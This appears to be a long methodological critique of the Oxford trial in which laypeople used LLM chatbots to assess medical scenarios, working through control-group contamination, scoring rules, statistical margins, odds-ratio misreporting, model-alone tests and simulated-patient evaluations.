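The control group could use "any methods", which could include a chatbot. Daily Sabah reports that one in six US adults asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month, and some of the British control group probably did too. Because the study was online, participants could also open a chatbot in another browser tab.

Suppose a share *p* of the control group used a chatbot and did exactly as well as people in the chatbot arms. The trial would then show

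observed difference = (1 − *p*) × true difference.

In the control group, 47.0% of responses named a relevant condition, compared with at most 34.5% in the chatbot arms, a difference of 12.5 points. If one-sixth of the control group had used chatbots, the true difference would be 12.5 ÷ (5/6) = 15 points. Chatbot use in the control group would make a difference look smaller but couldn't reverse it, so it can't explain why that group did better at naming conditions. It could have hidden part of a small benefit for dispositions, for example by reducing a true gain of three points to two and a half, but that would hardly change anyone's view of the trial.

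Some people in the control group may have used an LLM without realizing it. By late 2024, Google had begun to show British users AI-written summaries above some of its search results, so a participant who searched for "sudden headache stiff neck" might have read a paragraph written by an LLM. This is different from a conversation, because the person types a few words, gets one summary and can check it against the links below. But if many people in the control group relied on summaries, the trial partly compared one way of using an LLM with another.

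A team repeating the trial now would face much more of this, and a finding of no difference between the arms would be harder to interpret. The simplest precaution is to ask people in the control group what they used and, with their permission, save the pages they saw. The team could also add an arm whose search results have the summaries removed. That would compare chatbots with older kinds of search more cleanly, but fewer and fewer people search that way at home.

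### Participants who knew they were talking to a machine

Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, and those who did may have told it less than they would have told a GP. The University of Würzburg (2026) reports that people describe their symptoms less well when they write for an AI than when they write for medical professionals. In that study, according to DocCheck, 500 people wrote simulated reports about an unusual headache and about flu, and half of them believed that a doctor would read the reports. The Oxford participants had a very similar task.

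Knowing that the advice came from an AI may also have affected how participants took it. In a separate study described by the University of Würzburg, people rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed an AI had been involved. A participant with that attitude could discount a correct warning about a hemorrhage.

The case for removing such effects is weaker here than in a drug trial, where researchers want to know what the chemical does apart from what patients expect of it. People at home also know that they are typing to a machine, and if this makes them careless or suspicious, that is part of what happens when the public uses chatbots. The trial measured the combined effect of the chatbots' replies and what participants brought to the conversation, so the replies alone may not explain the poor results. A team could separate the two by telling some participants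 that a doctor was writing the replies, but this would mean deceiving them.

### Recruiting 1,298 adults

The participants were adults in the UK who took part online. Bean and colleagues say they selected them to represent the demographics of the UK adult population, and The Star reports that most had no medical training.

To get a representative sample, researchers usually stratify it. They divide the population into groups by characteristics such as age and sex, and recruit from each group in proportion to its size. If women over 65 made up a tenth of UK adults, a sample of 1,298 should include about 130 of them, and the researchers would reserve those places for them until they were filled. Without stratification, an online study tends to fill up with whoever answers first.

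Stratifying a sample controls only the characteristics that researchers choose, and the rest depend on chance and on the habits of people who join online panels. Kirk and colleagues, for example, recruited through Prolific, one of the Oxford trial's funders, and matched their British sample to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. They still found that it differed somewhat from recent census figures, and they could correct only part of the difference. Their participants worldwide were also disproportionately white, Western and educated.

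A 75-year-old who answers online surveys for money is probably more comfortable with a keyboard than most people of that age. They may also describe symptoms to a chatbot more fluently, in which case the trial overstates how well the general population would do with chatbots. But they are probably better at searching the web too, so the trial could either overstate or understate the difference between the chatbot and control groups. People who can't read English well or have no internet connection are not represented.

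The quality of the sample affects how well the trial's result applies to the country as a whole. It doesn't undermine the comparison between the arms, because random assignment gave each arm a similar mix of participants.

### One or two scenarios each

Each participant answered up to two scenarios, and the team recruited until every arm had 600 responses, enough to estimate a percentage to within about four points. Reports of the trial often misstate the number of scenarios. According to heise online, each person received one, while The Decoder and Nature Asia report that participants worked through ten.

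Neither version fits the number of responses. The four arms had 600 responses each, for a total of 2,400. If the 1,298 participants had answered one scenario each, there would be 1,298 responses, and ten each would make 12,980. If everyone answered one or two, 1,102 people must have answered two and 196 must have answered one, assuming that the team discarded no responses.

Giving each participant ten scenarios would have been much cheaper, because 240 people could have supplied all 2,400 responses. But ten responses from one person carry less information than ten from different people. For example, someone who distrusts hospitals will probably choose too little care repeatedly. People also get tired and learn from earlier scenarios. A participant who has just assessed scenarios about a brain hemorrhage and a blood clot in the lungs will start to expect emergencies, and will judge a common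 cold less accurately. Giving each person one scenario would have avoided these problems completely, but it would have required 2,400 people.

Stopping a trial at a set number of responses is harmless as long as the number doesn't depend on the results. But chance differences often appear during a trial and fade if it continues, so researchers who check the results as they arrive and stop once they like them can mistake one for a real effect.

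### The task on the screen

Participants in the chatbot arms had to send at least one message and could then continue for as long as they liked. The team asked participants to name a condition and a level of care and, according to Science News, to explain why they had reached their conclusion.

The one-message rule ensured that every response in the chatbot arms followed at least some contact with the model. Without it, some participants would have skipped the chatbot and answered from their own knowledge. Their responses would still have counted in the chatbot arms, since removing them would have undone the random assignment, making the trial less informative about chatbots.

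The trial required only one message, and paid volunteers may do no more than the minimum. Kirk and colleagues required at least two turns per conversation and asked people to vary the length between two and ten. The average was 3.4, with a sharp drop after the second turn. If the Oxford participants behaved in the same way, some of the short conversations came from people who wanted to finish rather than people who felt they had learned enough. The team could have required five messages, but that would have tested conversations many users would never have at home, where patients also stop early, for instance because they want to get back to bed.

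### Acting out an illness

None of the participants had the illness they were asking about. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford University, told the New York Times that people might deal with a chatbot differently when the question concerns their own health.

The control group was acting too, which answers part of the objection. If acting makes people careless, it makes them careless with Google as well, and both groups do worse. Acting could explain the difference between the groups only if it harmed chatbot users more than people who search. This is possible because a search for two or three symptoms takes a few words, and the person can then browse until something fits. A conversation depends more on the user, who has to describe the problem and keep going if the first reply is vague. A person in real pain has a reason to do so that a volunteer lacks.

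In other ways, acting made the chatbot users' job easier, since the scenario had already listed their symptoms. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Andrew Bean told Riddle, and this was true even of participants who had just read the relevant facts. Nathalie Volkheimer, the user experience specialist, told VentureBeat that real patients also lie out of embarrassment or shame, which participants had no reason to feel about an invented patient's drinking.

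These points make the trial's percentages a poor guide to how often sick people get the right answer from a chatbot, but they affect the comparison between the arms less. The Decoder similarly argues that acting from a script may be closer to reality than giving a model the case directly, but is still different from being ill. Only studies of real patients can show how large that difference is.

A related complaint is that the trial was unfair to the chatbots, because participants left out facts that any doctor would have needed. Lumley replies that doctors, like lawyers and plumbers, are trained to draw out those facts, and that nothing in principle prevents a chatbot from learning to do the same.

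### Newer models

OpenAI objected that the trial tested an old product. A spokesperson told Riddle that the company had since corrected some of the problems. The trial did come out 21 months after GPT-4o's release. Almost any trial published in a journal will have this problem, because AI companies release new models faster than journals review papers.

Adam Mahdi argues that the models already had the medical knowledge, and that it would have been hard to improve. "The problem was interaction with people," he told Science News. His argument is persuasive for naming conditions, where the models scored 94.9% on their own. A better model could have gained only about five points, while the people using the models scored some 60 points lower than the models alone.

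The answer is weaker for dispositions, because the models alone matched the doctors in only 56.3% of cases. Some of the shortfall may have come from debatable reference answers, but a newer model could still have much room to improve, and its users might benefit.

Mahdi's answer also counters only the claim that newer models know more. OpenAI made another claim about how ChatGPT interacts with users. A spokesperson told the New York Times that, according to company figures, ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions about six times as often as it used to. Bean had called for chatbots to ask questions as doctors do, and said users should not have to craft the perfect question.

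A sixfold increase may still be small if the starting point was low. For example, a model that asked a follow-up question in 2% of conversations would now ask one in 12%. The question also has to be the right one. Asking the student how fast his headache came on would point to the hemorrhage, while asking whether he has been drinking would distract from it. OpenAI's figure measures how often the model asks questions and doesn't show whether people made better decisions after answering them.

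The trial's results therefore don't show how well the public does with the chatbots of late 2026, though repeating the trial with those chatbots could. Reuters reports that the team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time. Each one will need a new control group as well as new chatbots, because people who searched the web in 2024 saw far fewer AI summaries than people do now.

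## Scoring the answers and comparing the groups

Each of the trial's 2,400 responses contained one or more suspected illnesses and a level of care. The researchers marked each part separately as right or wrong. The main results are therefore percentages of responses, not people, and depend heavily on what counted as right.

### Any condition on the list

A response was scored as correct about the illness if it named at least one relevant condition, even if its other guesses were wrong. For the student with the headache, "hangover, migraine or subarachnoid hemorrhage" scored as well as "subarachnoid hemorrhage" alone. This is reasonable, since a worried person mainly needs to have thought of the right possibility, but it favors long lists. If each guess had an independent 30% chance of being right, a response with two guesses would be scored as correct 51% of the time.

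Most people seem to have named only one condition. dhart31, a blogger who reviewed the trial against the CONSORT checklist, gives an average of 1.33 conditions per response. The AI tool Claude Code drafted that review, and dhart31 warns that it made many errors, especially with numbers. Some of the figures are consistent, since the sizes given for the four arms add up to 1,298 and the P values match the test results beside them. An average for each arm would be more useful than the overall one, because people might list more possibilities after seeing a page of search results than after reading a chatbot's reply. That alone could raise the control group's score.

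Participants typed their conditions freely, so the team needed a rule for misspelled answers like "subaracnoid hemorrage". According to dhart31, the researchers used fuzzy matching, in which software accepts an answer if it differs from a listed name by at most 20% of the characters. The usual way to measure the difference is to count the letters one would have to add, remove or change. This answer is three letters away from the British spelling, "subarachnoid haemorrhage", which has 24 characters including the space. That is a difference of 12.5%, so the answer would count.

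A rule like this allows for misspellings but doesn't account for meaning. "Bleed on the brain" shares few letters with the medical term and would be marked wrong unless someone had added it to the list. "Hypotension" (low blood pressure) is only two letters from "hypertension" (high blood pressure), a difference of 17%, so a participant could score a point for naming the opposite illness. The team did test how well the threshold worked, according to the same review. Two doctors could instead have marked the answers without knowing which arm they came from, which is feasible for 2,400 answers of a few words each.

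Matching errors distort the comparison only if they affect one group more than another. Chatbot users could copy a medical term from the reply, while someone in the control group who had asked a friend might use everyday words. In that case, the software would have rejected more good answers from the control group, and the control group's real lead would be slightly larger than reported.

### An exact match on disposition

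A participant's choice of care level counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' answer, so choosing the emergency department when a case called for an ambulance was scored the same as choosing to stay at home.

Someone guessing at random among five levels would be right one time in five. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, reports that laypeople's accuracy ranged from 47.3% to 62.4%. The Oxford participants did slightly worse, but the number of levels affects such figures, since a random guess on a three-level scale is right one time in three.

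### What the groups scored

| Share of responses | Best chatbot arm | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 34.5% | 47.0% |
| Chose the doctors' disposition | 44.2% | about 43% |

The control group scored 12.5 points higher than the best chatbot arm at naming conditions. On disposition, all four arms scored around 43%, heise online reports. The press release on Nature Asia describes both results as "no better than the control group", which is true but understates the first result, where chatbot users did clearly worse.

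These percentages leave out people who dropped out. Hopewell and colleagues recommend analyzing all randomized participants in their assigned arms, because dropping people can undo the balance that random assignment created. According to dhart31, 101 people left the trial partway through: 30 from the Llama 3 arm, 26 from GPT-4o, 25 from Command R+ and 20 from the control group. The dropout rates are similar and too low to explain the gap in naming conditions. Even if the best chatbot arm had lost 30 people who would each have given two right answers, and the control group had lost 20 who would each have given two wrong ones, the control group would still have scored higher, at 44.1% compared with 40.5%.

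According to the same review, GPT-4o sometimes failed to reply in time, so the team replaced 98 participants in that arm. This is a little more troubling, because if the replacements went straight into the GPT-4o arm, they weren't randomly assigned, and they may have joined on different days from everyone else. But the Llama 3 and Command R+ arms showed the same pattern of results, so the replacements can't explain it.

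### Margins of error with 600 responses

A different 600 responses would have given a slightly different percentage. The usual margin of error sets a range wide enough to include the true value in about 95 of 100 similar trials. For a share of 44% in a single arm, it is

1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.040,

or 4 points either way. A difference between two arms carries the uncertainty of both, so its margin is √2 times as large, about 5.6 points.

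Comparing the groups requires a margin for the difference between their scores. Hopewell and colleagues say that researchers often mistakenly give a separate range for each group instead. For example, if two arms scored 44% and 50%, the difference of 6 points would be larger than its margin of 5.6. But their separate ranges, 40 to 48 and 46 to 54, overlap, so a reader who saw only those might conclude that the arms didn't differ.

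The 12.5-point gap in naming conditions has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the plausible range is 7 to 18. If chatbots and usual sources were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance in roughly one in 100,000 trials. Correcting for the six comparisons therefore hardly matters for this result. A strict correction would lower the P-value threshold from 5% to 0.8%, and dhart31 lists a P value below 0.1% for all three chatbots.

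Each scenario had about 60 responses per arm, so the margin of error for a single scenario is nearly 13 percentage points for one arm and 18 for the difference between two arms. If a chatbot had raised the share of people who sent the student to the hospital from 50% to 65%, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant.

### Two responses from one person

All these margins treat the 600 responses in an arm as independent, but most came from people who answered twice, and two responses from one person carry less information than two from different people. Each person could give at most two responses, so to reach 600, 299 of the 301 people in the control group must have answered twice, as must 260 of the 340 in the GPT-4o arm.

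Statisticians measure the loss with a design effect. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives the formula as

design effect = 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*,

where *N* is the number of responses per person and *ρ* is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0 means that one response says nothing about the other, and 1 means that they always match. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative. With two responses each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.2, and 600 responses are worth 500. The margin on a difference between arms grows from 5.6 points to about 6.2.

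The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. In the worst case, each participant's two responses would always match, and an arm would provide only as much information as about 300 independent responses. The margin of error on the gap in naming conditions would then rise from 5.5 points to 7.8, which is still smaller than the 12.5-point gap. Repeated responses therefore can't overturn that result, but they make it harder to rule out a modest difference in disposition.

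Researchers can estimate the correlation from the data and allow for it. For tests of language models, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error according to how closely the scores within each group of related answers agree. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead used a statistical model with a separate term for each participant, to allow for some people being better judges than others. Their trial had 600 participants in Germany, who each judged one case before and after seeing advice. For the Oxford trial, dhart31 lists ordinary chi-squared tests, which compare the counts of right and wrong answers in two arms as if every response came from a different person.

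### Only ten scenarios

Responses to the same scenario also resemble each other, because some cases are harder than others. Whether this widens the margins of error depends on the question the researchers want to answer. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) explains that the ordinary margins are right if a study includes every group the researchers care about. If the groups are a sample from a larger number, the margins also have to reflect which groups happened to be sampled. The researchers can't tell from the data which of these applies, so they have to decide from what they know about the study.

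For the question of how people do on these ten scenarios, the trial has 600 responses per arm and the margins above are about right. For the question of how people do with illness in general, it has something closer to ten observations. Say that the gap between a chatbot and the control group varied from one scenario to another with a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure). The margin on the average gap would then be

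2.26 × 15 ÷ √10 ≈ 10.7 points,

where 2.26 replaces 1.96 because ten is such a small sample. The 12.5-point gap in naming conditions would just exceed this margin. On disposition, where the observed difference was close to zero, chatbots could improve or worsen people's choices by ten points across illnesses in general, and a trial of this size might not show it.

Even this calculation is generous, because doctors chose the ten scenarios and the calculation treats them as a random sample of the illnesses people have.

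### Was the control group "76% more likely" to be right?

VentureBeat reported that the control group was "76% more likely to identify the correct conditions" than people using chatbots, which doesn't match the percentages in the same article. The control group scored 47.0% and the best chatbot arm 34.5%, so the control group was 36% more likely to be right than that arm (47.0 ÷ 34.5 = 1.36). For the control group to be 76% more likely to be right than chatbot users overall, the three chatbot arms would have to average 26.7% (47.0 ÷ 1.76), but Science News gives their average as 35%.

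The likely explanation is that 1.76 is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the control group, 47.0% of responses were right and 53.0% were wrong, so the odds of being right were 0.470 ÷ 0.530 = 0.887. If these were 1.76 times the odds among chatbot users, the chatbot users' odds were 0.887 ÷ 1.76 = 0.504, and the share of their responses that were right was

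0.504 ÷ (1 + 0.504) ≈ 33.5%.

The 33.5% average for the chatbot groups is calculated from published numbers; the team did not report it. It is consistent with the best chatbot group's 34.5% and with the rounded average in Science News. The control group was about 40% more likely to name a relevant condition (47.0 ÷ 33.5 ≈ 1.4).

dhart31 describes 1.76 as a ratio of odds and gives a 95% range of 1.45 to 2.13, which makes another check possible. An odds ratio of 1.76 from 600 control responses and 1,800 chatbot responses should have a range of about 1.46 to 2.12, nearly the same as the published one. A ratio of shares of 1.76 would have a narrower range, about 1.57 to 1.97. The review also says that the control group was "1.57 times more likely" to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had flagged. That is probably an odds ratio too, and the true ratio of shares would again be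 smaller.

Odds ratios and ratios of shares are almost the same when an event is rare, but they differ more as it becomes common. In *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) say the difference starts to matter when the event's frequency reaches about 10%. They describe a well-known case in which researchers reported an odds ratio of 0.6 for doctors referring black patients, compared with white patients, for a heart procedure. A newspaper wrote that black patients were 40% less likely to be referred, when they were actually 7% less likely.

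Knol and colleagues surveyed 288 trials from leading medical journals and found no report that explicitly treated an odds ratio as a ratio of shares, but also none that warned readers against doing so. Careful wording may not prevent the misreading. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* points out that journalists and other readers naturally take "2.7 times the odds" to mean "2.7 times more likely".

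Unlike a ratio of shares, an odds ratio doesn't depend on whether one counts successes or failures. Comparing shares, the control group was about 40% more likely to be right, but chatbot users were only about 25% more likely to be wrong (66.5% against 53.0%). Both figures describe the same responses, so a writer can make the difference sound more or less alarming by choosing between them.

The absolute difference is harder to misread. Out of every 100 responses, about 13 or 14 more were right in the control group. Hopewell and colleagues ask researchers to report both a relative and an absolute effect for outcomes of this kind, partly because doctors and laypeople tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative one. Reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found both in only 8% to 20% of trial reports.

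### No better does not mean equal

The University of Oxford wrote in its news release on the trial that people using LLMs "did not make better decisions" than people using traditional methods. heise online made the stronger claim that all groups performed equally on disposition. The trial supports Oxford's statement, but it was too small to establish that the groups performed equally.

A statistical test assesses whether the data would be surprising if there were no difference between the groups. If the data would not be surprising, there may be no difference, or the trial may have been too small to detect one. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* warns that researchers can't tell which is true from a non-significant P value alone, and that they need further evidence to argue for no effect.

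The trial could have missed a modest benefit from a chatbot. A comparison of two arms with 600 independent responses each would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true increase of 8 percentage points in the share of correct dispositions, but only about a 40% chance of detecting an increase of 5 points. A 5-point increase would still interest a health service, since 50 more people in every thousand would choose the right place to go.

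The chi-squared values in dhart31 narrow this down a little. They are 0.17 for GPT-4o, 0.34 for Llama 3 and 0.03 for Command R+, each compared with the control group. The square root of each value is the size of the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, which here is about 2.9 points. The largest difference, for Llama 3, was therefore about √0.34 × 2.9 ≈ 1.7 points. If it favored Llama 3, the margin of 5.6 points means the true effect could be anywhere from about 4 points worse than usual sources to 7 points better. A large benefit on these scenarios is therefore unlikely, but a small benefit or a small harm remains possible.

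Combining the three chatbot groups gives 1,800 responses to compare with the control group's 600 and reduces the margin to about 4.6 points. This comparison addresses the broader question of whether having one of these chatbots helps on average, but it could hide one good chatbot among two poor ones. There is little sign of that here because the differences between the arms are so small.

To show that two groups are practically equal, researchers must state the smallest difference that would matter, then check that the whole plausible range for the true difference stays within that limit. If the limit were 5 points either way, a range of −4 to 7 would fail because it extends past 5. With that limit, and assuming no real difference, a trial would need about 2,100 independent responses per arm to have an 80% chance of passing, three and a half times as many as the Oxford team collected.

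### Errors in opposite directions

Two groups with the same score may not be equally safe. For example, two groups of 100 people might each get 44 dispositions right. In one group, 50 of the 56 errors might send people to the hospital unnecessarily, while in the other, 50 might keep people at home who should have gone. Both groups would score 44% on exact match, even though the first group's errors would mostly waste time and the second group's could lead to deaths.

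Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the German trial. Kopka, Wang and colleagues showed participants advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker, and asked them to choose among emergency care, a doctor's visit and self-care. The overall accuracy of those who saw ChatGPT's advice hardly changed, from 54.8% before to 54.2% after, so it did not show that the advice had made them more cautious. The share of correct answers fell by half on self-care cases, from 16.3% to 8.1%, and rose on emergencies, from 68.2% to 90.9%. The rise was not statistically significant, and the percentages are consistent with only 22 responses, with 15 correct before and 20 after. About 13% of participants switched to a more urgent option, and 4% to a less urgent one.

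An alternative is to score an answer as safe if it is at least as urgent as the reference answer. In *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, symptom checkers gave exactly the right advice in 57.7% of cases, and advice that was right or more urgent in 82.6%. So about 25% of the advice was too cautious and 17% was not cautious enough. This measure doesn't penalize excess caution, so a symptom checker that always advised calling an ambulance would score 100%.

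Reporting the two kinds of error separately avoids this. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* did so for three recent chatbots answering questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 4.7% of its responses, and Grok 4.1 did in 13.3%. Their rates of recommending too much care were closer, at 5.3% and 7.3%. Someone choosing between the two would learn more from these figures than from their exact-match scores of 77.3% and 63.3%.

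The average can also hide which cases the errors occur in. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 and found that most errors were in the least and most urgent cases. The tool rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. It recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions, but recommended that patients with failing lungs get checked within a day or two.

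According to dhart31's review, the Oxford team examined the direction of errors with Mann-Whitney tests, which use the order of the five levels instead of a simple right or wrong. The test compares each chatbot user's response with each control response and counts how often the chatbot user chose the more urgent level. Participants in all the arms tended to choose too little care. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 tended to choose more urgent levels than the control group did, but the differences were not statistically significant.

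Participants' general tendency to choose too little care may come partly from the choice of scenarios. Self-care and an ambulance are the two ends of the scale, so every error is an over-triage when self-care is right and an under-triage when an ambulance is right. If the set included more emergencies than mild cases, even people guessing at random would seem to underestimate the care needed. This doesn't affect the comparison between arms, because all four faced the same scenarios.

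Kopka and Feufel recommend in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* that evaluations report accuracy at each level of urgency, the safety of the advice and the tendency to over-triage, alongside the overall score. The Oxford trial spread ten scenarios over five levels, so each arm had on average two scenarios and 120 responses per level. The margin of error on a difference between two arms at one level would be nearly 13 percentage points. The trial could therefore have shown that a chatbot often kept emergency patients at home, but probably not that it did so slightly more often than a search engine.

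## Testing the chatbots without people

The Oxford team ran three further tests with no human participants to find out whether the chatbots lacked the medical knowledge or whether it failed to come through in their conversations with participants. The scores of the four arms couldn't settle this because they measured only how well participants did.

| Test | What the chatbot received | Who gave the final answer |
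|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | A written question with a choice of answers | The chatbot |
| Model-alone test | The full scenario | The chatbot |
| Simulated patients | Messages from a second LLM that had the scenario | The second LLM |
| The trial itself | Messages from a person who had the scenario | The person |

Each row is closer to what happens at home than the one above it, so a drop in score from one row to the next roughly measures the effect of the added difficulty.

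### The full scenario, straight to the model

In the model-alone test, the researchers gave each LLM the same scenarios that participants read, without a person choosing which symptoms to mention or interpreting the replies. The test measured the model's medical knowledge and its ability to apply it to a written case, which included ignoring irrelevant details such as the student's exams and his six flatmates. The Decoder lists the scores for each model.

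| Model | Named a relevant condition | Chose the doctors' disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average | 94.9% | 56.3% |

Running each of the ten scenarios once could produce only percentages that are multiples of 10, so the team must have run each one many times. An LLM usually picks each fragment of text partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Repeating the scenarios helps measure that variation, but it doesn't add new cases.

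The models were far weaker on disposition. Llama 3 almost always named a relevant condition but chose the right level of care less than half the time. Debatable reference answers probably don't explain all of this, because all three models were scored against the same answers and GPT-4o scored 16 points higher than Llama 3. Much of Llama 3's shortfall was therefore due to its own mistakes, unless GPT-4o's answers merely happened to match the doctors' on the doubtful cases.

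These scores affect how to interpret the trial's result on disposition. If every participant in the Llama 3 arm had pasted in the whole scenario and copied the model's answer, the arm would have scored 48.8%, about 6 points above the control group. The trial had only an even chance of detecting a difference that small. The lack of benefit in that arm could therefore come from the model's own poor advice, and it is weak evidence about how people converse with the model. Copying GPT-4o's answers would have put participants nearly 22 points ahead of the control group, but the participants who used it did not do detectably better than that group, so most of the advantage was lost during the conversations.

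People using a chatbot can score higher than the chatbot does alone, since they can overrule bad advice. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with a chatbot's help. With the weaker of the two models, people using the chatbot did better than the model alone on 44% of the questions and worse on 39%. With the stronger one, GPT-4o, they did better on 15% and worse on 57%.

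### Did experts write the input?

Ute Schmid, a professor of cognitive systems at the University of Bamberg, objects to comparing the models' scores with the participants'. She told heise online that it was "somewhat misleading" to describe the models as performing much better alone, because people with expertise and experience of LLMs had probably written the queries. She thinks the main problem is that users lack basic medical knowledge and practice in writing queries, according to *Health advice from a chatbot?*, published by bidt, the German research institute where she is a director.

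Testing the models alone still relied on a good deal of human work. In the case about a student, for example, doctors had decided to include the pain on looking down, whereas a chatbot on a phone doesn't start with a prepared case description. The 94.9% is best understood as an estimate of how often the models name a fitting illness after somebody competent has taken the patient's history.

There is also good evidence that results depend on who enters a case. In *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* (Meczner, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), people without medical training entered 114 written cases into one symptom checker. When three testers interpreted the cases freely, all three got the same top diagnosis in only 36 of them. Another three worked from main complaints that doctors had picked out and followed strict rules about which other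 symptoms to accept. All three got the same top diagnosis in 73 cases. Even then, the symptom checker's accuracy ranged from 43.9% to 57% depending on the tester.

But Schmid's objection doesn't explain the gap between the models and the participants because, as Lumley notes, both received the same information. The doctors' expertise was in the scenario, and participants could read every word of it, yet they still did far worse than the models.

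Polished wording may also matter less than Schmid suggests. Kopka and colleagues found that LLMs judged urgency better from patients' own posts than from textbook cases, although the team had discarded posts with too little detail. The larger danger is that users leave out facts or ask a different question. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which people ended up with a wrong answer, even though GPT-4o had answered the same question correctly in all 50 attempts when given its full text. In 64% of those conversations the model never gave the right answer, and in 69% the person's first real message did not closely rephrase the question.

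The researchers' experience with LLMs could still have helped them decide how to ask for an answer. Chang and colleagues found that the models' scores differed from those of people using them by an average of 21 points when the models had to reply with a single letter, but by only 10 when they could answer freely. The format of a model-alone test can therefore change the gap considerably, though hardly by enough to explain the 60-point gap between models and users in naming conditions in the Oxford trial.

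### Exam scores in 30 pairs

The team also compared the participants' results with the models' scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. heise online reports that the exam score was higher in 26 of 30 cases. Each case is most likely one model on one scenario, since there were three models and ten scenarios. GPT-4o's score on exam questions about gallstones, for example, would be compared with the share of GPT-4o users who got the gallstones scenario right. This is more informative than comparing each model's overall results, which would give only three pairs and could hide that a model does well on lung conditions but poorly on headaches.

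If the exam score and the user score were equally likely to be higher, a result of 26 or more out of 30 pairs would occur by chance about three times in 100,000. The pairs aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, because each scenario appears three times, but the direction of the result is still hardly in doubt.

The count is less informative about whether exams can predict how users will do. If every model scored exactly 40 points higher on an exam than its users did on every scenario, the exam score would be higher in all 30 comparisons, but subtracting 40 would predict the users' results perfectly. An exam fails as a predictor when the gap varies from case to case, so that a high score goes with good user results for one illness and terrible ones for another.

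The Oxford data contain at least some cases of this kind. According to heise online, exam scores above 80% sometimes went with user results below 20%. Guessing accounts for little of such a gap. On questions with four options, a model that knew 73% of the answers and guessed the rest would score

0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25 ≈ 0.80,

so guessing adds only about 7 points. Chance doesn't explain it either, since about 60 responses per pair are enough to tell 20% from 80%.

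A correlation across the 30 pairs would show how well exam scores predict performance with people. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.45, across their 396 questions, between a model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using it. If the two had differed only by sampling error, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94. GPT-4o beat a small version of Llama by 25 points when the models were tested alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them. A hospital that compared the two on exam scores might therefore pay for an advantage its patients would barely notice.

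### A second LLM in the patient's place

To test a chatbot without recruiting people, developers often have another LLM play the user. The Oxford team tried this with its own scenarios. In the instructions VentureBeat quotes, the team told the LLM to play a patient assessing their own symptoms, using the case and help from an AI model. It was to "simplify terminology used in the given paragraph to layman language", keep its messages reasonably short, and avoid using medical knowledge or making up new symptoms.

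These simulated patients talked to the same three chatbots and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, at least 26 percentage points more often than the human participants. That was still 34 points lower than in the model-alone test, even though there was an LLM on both sides of the conversation. The test can't show whether the short messages, the plain language or the ban on medical knowledge caused the drop. The researchers could find out by removing one instruction at a time.

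The ban on medical knowledge was the hardest instruction to follow. An LLM can avoid words like "subarachnoid", but its training still affects which three facts about a headache it mentions. Balog and Bakken (2026) tested a similar instruction in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* by asking LLMs to answer questions as fifth-graders would. Real pupils got 69% right, while the six models got between 96% and 98.5%.

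A simulated patient has other advantages over a human participant that aren't written into any prompt. It has the whole scenario available at every turn, processes long replies in full, and has no financial incentive to finish quickly.

### What a better average would leave open

If simulated patients always scored 26 points too high, they would still be useful, because researchers could subtract the difference. A developer choosing between two chatbots wouldn't need to subtract it. Suppose people score 30% with one chatbot and 40% with the other. A simulation that gives 56% and 66% still leads the developer to the better chatbot, while one that gives 40% and 30% has exactly the right average but leads to the worse one.

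To predict human results, a simulation has to rank chatbots in the same order as tests with people would, and its simulated patients have to do poorly on the same scenarios as people. They also have to respond to changes in the chatbot as people would, or a developer may add a feature that helps only simulated patients.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users both understated and overstated how often an AI agent succeeded with people on customer-service tasks. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded with 60% of simulated users, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. Part of this pattern can arise by chance, since extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. But errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average,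 so an overall score that looked right would not have revealed them.

In the ChatBench study, adding a simulated user made predictions of real people's scores worse. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user, with no special training, and the resulting scores had a correlation of about 0.4 with the real ones. The models' own free-text answers, with no user, had correlations of 0.49 and 0.61. The simulated users rarely made human mistakes, so far too many questions received a perfect score.

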